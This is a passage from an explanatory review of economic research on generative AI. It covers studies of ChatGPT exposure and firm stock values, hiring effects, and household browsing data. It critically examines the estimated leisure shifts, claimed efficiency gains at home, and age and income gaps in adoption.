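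Share prices and profits also rose more at firms whose exposure came from core tasks. Eisfeldt and colleagues concluded that investors were mainly pricing in the replacement of workers, and that owners had gained more from the technology than workers had.

Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, asked whether the paper assumed its conclusion. A score based on whether ChatGPT halves the time for a task may pick out the tasks where it replaces people. Dessaint suggested using a country without ChatGPT as a comparison. The definition cannot fully explain the results, though, because the same scores are associated with more job postings when the exposed tasks are supplemental.

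Dessaint's second objection is harder to answer. If help with supplemental tasks makes workers more productive, it should also make their firms more valuable, but the estimates imply the opposite. In the stock return test, the effect of a firm's exposure is

0.380 − 1.937 × supplemental share,

which turns negative once the share passes about 20 percent. The average firm's share is 20.5 percent, so the problem is not limited to unusual firms, although the test gives more weight to large companies. More productive workers might take the gain in higher pay, but that would leave shareholders no worse off than before. The result therefore supports the link between core tasks and higher share prices, but not the broader idea that both kinds of exposure benefit owners.

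Dessaint also noted that the full cost of using AI, including computing, upgrades and errors, was unclear. The savings depend on that cost as much as on the wages.

### Adoption, hiring and newer models

An exposure score measures what a firm could do with generative AI, which may differ from what it does. The early evidence mostly showed firms talking about the technology. The share of S&P 500 companies that mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls rose from under 5 percent to 27 percent in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, and Eisfeldt and colleagues found that more exposed firms were more likely to mention it. Schubert later looked for evidence of use in job advertisements. In one, a real estate firm said that a new employee would work with the firm's own chatbot. By the end of 2024, highly exposed firms were much more likely to advertise for generative AI skills, especially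 if they already employed many people with technical skills.

Researchers have found less change in total employment. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed audience in May 2026 that they were mostly finding "relatively small employment effects so far", and suggested that firms might still be experimenting or that gains in some jobs were hiding losses in others. These small effects are compatible with the paper's own 0.6 percent fall in exposed employment, but they are a reason not to treat the 8 percent fall in postings as a count of lost jobs. The Upjohn Institute's *Employment Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a grant description from March 2026, described the evidence on AI and the labor market as still "limited".

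Evidence from later stock market events is mixed. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2026) covers the January 2025 release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that companies can run themselves. US firms that already used generative AI or planned to do so gained 1.2 percent relative to other firms, and the gain was larger for firms that were short of money or had secrets to protect. This fits the idea that investors value cheaper AI, although the comparison is based on firms' use of AI and plans to use it, not on their workers' tasks.

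Software companies instead lost value in February and March 2026. Chava pointed out that many of the data-rich firms that investors had expected to benefit fell when Anthropic and OpenAI released tools that competed with their products. The workforce score covers only what a software company can save on programmers, and the company can still lose customers to the same technology.

The scores also describe what ChatGPT could do in early 2023, and models have since far surpassed it. The paralegal's research scored 0.5 because the model could not search the internet, which chatbots now do routinely. The first version had a separate category for tasks that would require a model to process images. Chava said that by May 2026, leading models could complete about half of the tasks in one benchmark that would take a person 16 hours. Schubert gave the example of reading every S&P 500 company's earnings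 calls and reporting the main problem each company raised, which would take an analyst several months but which an AI agent can finish overnight.

Schubert estimated the value of the 2023 technology at about $1 trillion a year by multiplying each occupation's total wages by its share of exposed tasks and by a 50 percent productivity gain. Schubert called the estimate very rough, and newer exposure scores would make it larger. The workers at risk could also change, since an agent that carries out a long assignment on its own can do more of the core tasks that protected many jobs in 2023.

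## What ChatGPT does to time use at home

When someone uses ChatGPT to plan a trip or make sense of a tax form, the benefit doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tried to measure that benefit from the websites that American households visit. Michael Blank is a finance economist at Stanford, and the other two also wrote the study of firms. They found that households that started using ChatGPT spent much more time on online leisure but no more on online chores. They concluded that ChatGPT had roughly doubled people's efficiency at those chores. The data give some support for the shift toward leisure, but the efficiency figure depends heavily on an economic model.

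### Browsing records from home computers

Comscore, which measures website audiences, offers households free software and other rewards for installing a program that records which web pages their computer opens, when and for how long. Blank and colleagues used records from more than 200,000 households for 2021 to 2024 and left out computers labeled as work machines. Their main estimates compare 2022 with 2024 and cover 42,886 households.

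The researchers had an OpenAI language model list five typical activities for each of the 160,000 most visited sites, then label each site as productive, leisure or mixed. "Productive" covers anything people do online mainly to get it done, such as homework, job hunting, shopping and paperwork. Google and Amazon count as productive, Facebook and ESPN as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. The label applies to the whole site, so a Google search for cat videos counts as productive, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* points out.

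The model also judged how many of a site's five activities ChatGPT could do, much as the earlier study scored the tasks in each occupation. Facebook and Netflix score 0, Amazon 2, Google 3, the job site Indeed 4 and Wikipedia 5. Each household then gets an exposure score:

exposure = share of 2021 browsing time spent on sites that score 4 or 5.

A household that spent 60 hours on Google, 30 on Facebook and 10 on Wikipedia would have an exposure score of 10 percent, close to the average of 10.7 percent. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of the most exposed third of households had used ChatGPT, compared with 12 percent of the least exposed third. Among households of similar income and age in the same metropolitan area, those with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT.

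### The effect of adopting ChatGPT

Comparing users with non-users could mislead. Losing a job, for example, may lead someone both to start writing cover letters with ChatGPT and to spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used the 2021 exposure score as an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but affects its later browsing only through that adoption.

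Suppose two groups of 1,000 households differ only in their 2021 browsing (the numbers here are invented). In the first group, 200 households adopt ChatGPT, and in the second, 150 do. If average leisure browsing grows by 5 percent more in the first group, the 50 extra adopters must account for all of the extra growth. They are 5 percent of the group, so their leisure browsing must have doubled.

In the real data, multiplying a household's exposure by about 2.7 raised adoption by 1.9 percentage points and leisure browsing by 2.9 percent. Dividing the increase in browsing by the increase in adoption gives an effect of about 150 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), or e^1.5, which is about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing. The ranges below follow from the paper's test statistics.

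| Outcome | Estimated effect of adoption | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure time | 4.5 times as much | 1.1 to 18 times |
| Productive time | Up 1% | About 0.4 to 3 times |
| Total time | 3.5 times as much | 1.3 to 9.5 times |
| Leisure share of browsing | Up 31 points | 16 to 45 points |
| Productive share of browsing | Down 21 points | 6 to 37 points |

The change in shares is the firmest result. "Unchanged" productive time could mean anything from a fall of more than half to almost a tripling. The multiples are also hard to reconcile. In 2021, about 55 percent of browsing time went to productive sites and 27 percent to mixed ones. If the rest was leisure and grew 4.5 times while productive and mixed time stayed the same, total time would rise by about two-thirds, far short of 3.5 times. For low-income households, the same method gives a 93-fold increase in leisure browsing, which would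 take a household from ten minutes a day on leisure sites to more than 15 hours.

The method works only if 2021 browsing affects later leisure solely through ChatGPT. This is plausible because more and less exposed households had similar browsing trends in 2022, before the release, and the leisure gap opened mainly in 2024, when adoption rose sharply. The researchers also controlled for the broad types of site each household used. For example, they compared households that spent equal time on education sites but used different ones, such as Quizlet (which scores 5) and the course platform Canvas (which scores 3).

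Even a small flaw would matter, though, because the calculation divides by a small change in adoption. If the more exposed households' leisure browsing would have grown an extra 1 percent without ChatGPT, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be 53 log points too high, which is a third of the whole effect. One possible cause is children growing up. A teenager who used study sites in 2021 might have finished school by 2024 and used the same computer for games. The controls include the age of the head of the household but not the children's ages.

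Another problem is that Comscore's records cover only home computers, and exposed households may have been more likely to use ChatGPT on a phone. If exposure raised true adoption by twice as much as the records show, the estimated effect on leisure would fall from 4.5 times to about 2.1 times.

The direct comparison of users with non-users shows no shift to leisure. Users' productive browsing grew by 54 log points more than non-users', and their leisure browsing by 39 more, so the leisure share fell slightly. One would expect this if people try ChatGPT when they have a lot to do, which is why the researchers wanted an instrument. It also means the main result depends entirely on the instrument being valid.

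In the abstract of their November 2025 draft, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) wrote that adopting ChatGPT "reduces households' overall productive activities". By March 2026, they had revised the abstract to describe productive time as unchanged. They measured exposure using browsing from July 2021 to June 2022 in the draft and from calendar 2021 in the later version. In both versions, they report more leisure and interpret the pattern as greater efficiency.

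### What people were doing when they opened ChatGPT

To check whether the extra leisure came from people using ChatGPT for fun, Blank and colleagues looked at the other sites people visited in the same half hour as ChatGPT, because they could not see what anyone typed. About 80 percent of the browsing time in those half hours was productive and 8 percent was leisure. The productive share was 25 percentage points higher than for non-users of similar age and income at the same time of day and week.

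Google, Canvas, the design site Canva and the writing assistant QuillBot were unusually common around ChatGPT visits. YouTube, Facebook and Amazon were unusually rare, and so was Wikipedia, probably because ChatGPT had replaced it. The Wikipedia result shows a weakness of the approach, since people don't need to visit another site when ChatGPT answers their question completely. Another weakness is that people may have several unrelated things open at once.

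Still, this is good evidence that people mostly used ChatGPT for tasks. Many of those tasks were schoolwork. Half of the 30 sites most closely associated with ChatGPT visits were course platforms, textbook publishers and study aids, while shopping sites were less common than usual. In this study, a student who finishes an essay sooner because ChatGPT wrote it looks the same as a parent who finds a cheaper flight in less time, although the student may have learned less.

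In *AI, household time, and productivity*, Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) describe a similar pattern in data on Google's Gemini. Education, household management and dealing with government make up a larger share of Gemini conversations than of Americans' time, while cooking and housework make up a smaller share.

### From browsing time to efficiency

The records cover how long people spent on chores but not how much they got done. To estimate that, Blank and colleagues adapted a model by Mark Aguiar and coauthors of how people divide their time. The model treats chores as "time necessities", meaning that people with more time spend only a little more of it on them. Schubert gave the Atlanta Fed audience the example that people with twice as much time online don't do their taxes twice. Leisure, by contrast, is a "time luxury".

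The researchers used rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to measure how productive browsing normally grows relative to leisure browsing. When rain raised total browsing by 10 percent, productive browsing rose by about 9.3 percent and leisure browsing by 13.7 percent. Productive browsing therefore normally grows about 0.68 times as much as leisure browsing, measured in log points.

Take an invented household that spends 10 hours a month on online chores and 4 on online leisure:

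1. After it adopts ChatGPT, its leisure rises 4.5 times, to 18 hours.
2. That is a rise of 151 log points, so chores should rise by 0.68 × 151, or 102 log points, to about 28 hours.
3. Chores actually stay at about 10 hours.
4. The model treats the household as doing 28 hours' worth of chores in 10, an efficiency gain of about 176 percent.

This estimate is the top of the published range of 76 to 176 percent. It assumes that ChatGPT doesn't make leisure more rewarding. If it does make leisure more rewarding, that explains some of the extra leisure, and the gain for chores is smaller. How much smaller depends on how slowly extra time on an activity loses its value. The researchers set this parameter to 0.9, the midpoint of a plausible range taken partly from Aguiar's work.

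| Parameter for the value of extra time | ChatGPT does not improve leisure | Improves it half as much as chores | Improves it equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 176% | 174% | 174% |
| 0.90 (preferred) | 176% | 76% | 66% |
| 1.00 | 176% | 29% | 24% |
| 1.07 | 176% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

At the Atlanta Fed, Schubert called the estimates "very sensitive to various assumptions", and he wrote in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* that the right assumptions "can be debated". The table also leaves out statistical error. If the leisure estimate were at the low end of its 95 percent range, even the first column would fall to about 6 percent.

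A larger problem is that these percentages are what the paper calls "scaled" gains. When chores get faster, people in the model also do more of them, so time spent on chores falls by less than efficiency rises. With no change in leisure efficiency, the equation is

(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 1.01,

where δ is the actual efficiency gain and η is the percentage by which people increase the chores they get done when chores become 1 percent faster. The 176 percent figure comes from ignoring the factor (1 − η). It equals the actual gain only if η is zero, so that people do a fixed amount of chores however fast they become.

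At the preferred setting, however, η is about 0.84. Solving the equation for δ then implies that people do chores more than 500 times as fast as before. If leisure improves half as much, the figure is 32 times, and no combination in the table gives less than 23 times. People don't do their online chores even 23 times as fast, so either the estimated rise in leisure is too large or the model does not describe these households well. The paper should not have compared the 76 to 176 percent range with the gains of roughly 25 to 56 percent found in workplace experiments, because those experiments measured how fast people worked.

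Zhang has defended the size of the gains. "Unlike at work, people doing tasks at home aren't trained professionals," Zhang said in USC Marshall's *New Research Reveals AI Is Boosting Productivity at Home — But Not Equally* (2026). Zhang argued that they jump between websites and piece things together, and that "ChatGPT can replace all of that with a single conversation". Workplace studies support part of this, since less experienced workers often gained the most from AI. Zhang's argument is a good reason to expect larger gains at home than at work, but it doesn't help determine their size.

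The data also omit everything people do away from their computers. If a household moved its banking to a phone and its television watching to a laptop, its records would show more leisure and fewer chores even if its free time stayed the same. SIEPR's *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from Blank's institute at Stanford, says that ChatGPT users spent some of their freed time relaxing with friends, which browsing records cannot show. Coyle and colleagues note that in the main US survey of time use, the time spent on most detailed activities changed by only about five minutes over the two decades before 2024. Browsing on one computer can change much faster than that without a large change in how someone spends the day.

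### Who uses ChatGPT at home

By the end of 2024, 16 percent of households in the data had used ChatGPT on a home computer. Blank and colleagues found large differences by age and income.

| Household group | Had used ChatGPT, late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Oldest | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |

The coauthors describe a widening "generative AI divide". The gap in ChatGPT use grew from 8 to 14 percentage points by age and from 5 to 7 points by income. In relative terms, though, young households remained a little over twice as likely as old ones to have used ChatGPT, while high-income households went from 1.7 times as likely as low-income ones to 1.5 times as likely.

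Later surveys suggest that the age gap may have stopped growing. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), the gap in use between adults under 30 and those 65 and over rose from 29 points in 2023 to 48 in 2025, then fell to 42 in February 2026. Use among the older group almost doubled from 2025 to 2026, from 10 to 19 percent. Pew changed the question in 2026, so the narrowing may partly reflect the new wording. The gap for chatbots of any kind was 43 points in Pew's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don't use chatbots* (2026), so older people's use of other chatbots does not explain the ChatGPT gap.

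The income gap seems to persist, at least among families. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a survey of about 1,000 US parents and 1,800 teenagers by the research organization RAND, found that the gap widened between 2025 and 2026, with higher-income parents using AI more and encouraging their children to do the same.

Blank has spoken most about what this could mean. In the SIEPR article, Blank worries that older and poorer people will miss out on help with bills, health questions and new job skills. Blank's "glass-half-empty" reading of the leisure result is that users do not seem to be investing their free time in learning. Schubert has focused on policy. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert proposes free training or chatbot licenses for groups that lag behind, and criticizes a New York bill that would stop chatbots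 from giving some medical and legal advice. The USC article quotes Zhang only on the efficiency gains and attributes its concerns about inequality to the researchers as a group.

Young and high-income households use ChatGPT more than others do. Nobody has yet explained these gaps well, so it is unclear whether training or free licenses would close them. In the November 2025 draft, Blank and colleagues tested whether these households use ChatGPT more because they visit more of the sites it can replace. This accounted for only 3 to 13 percent of the age gap and 2 to 8 percent of the income gap.
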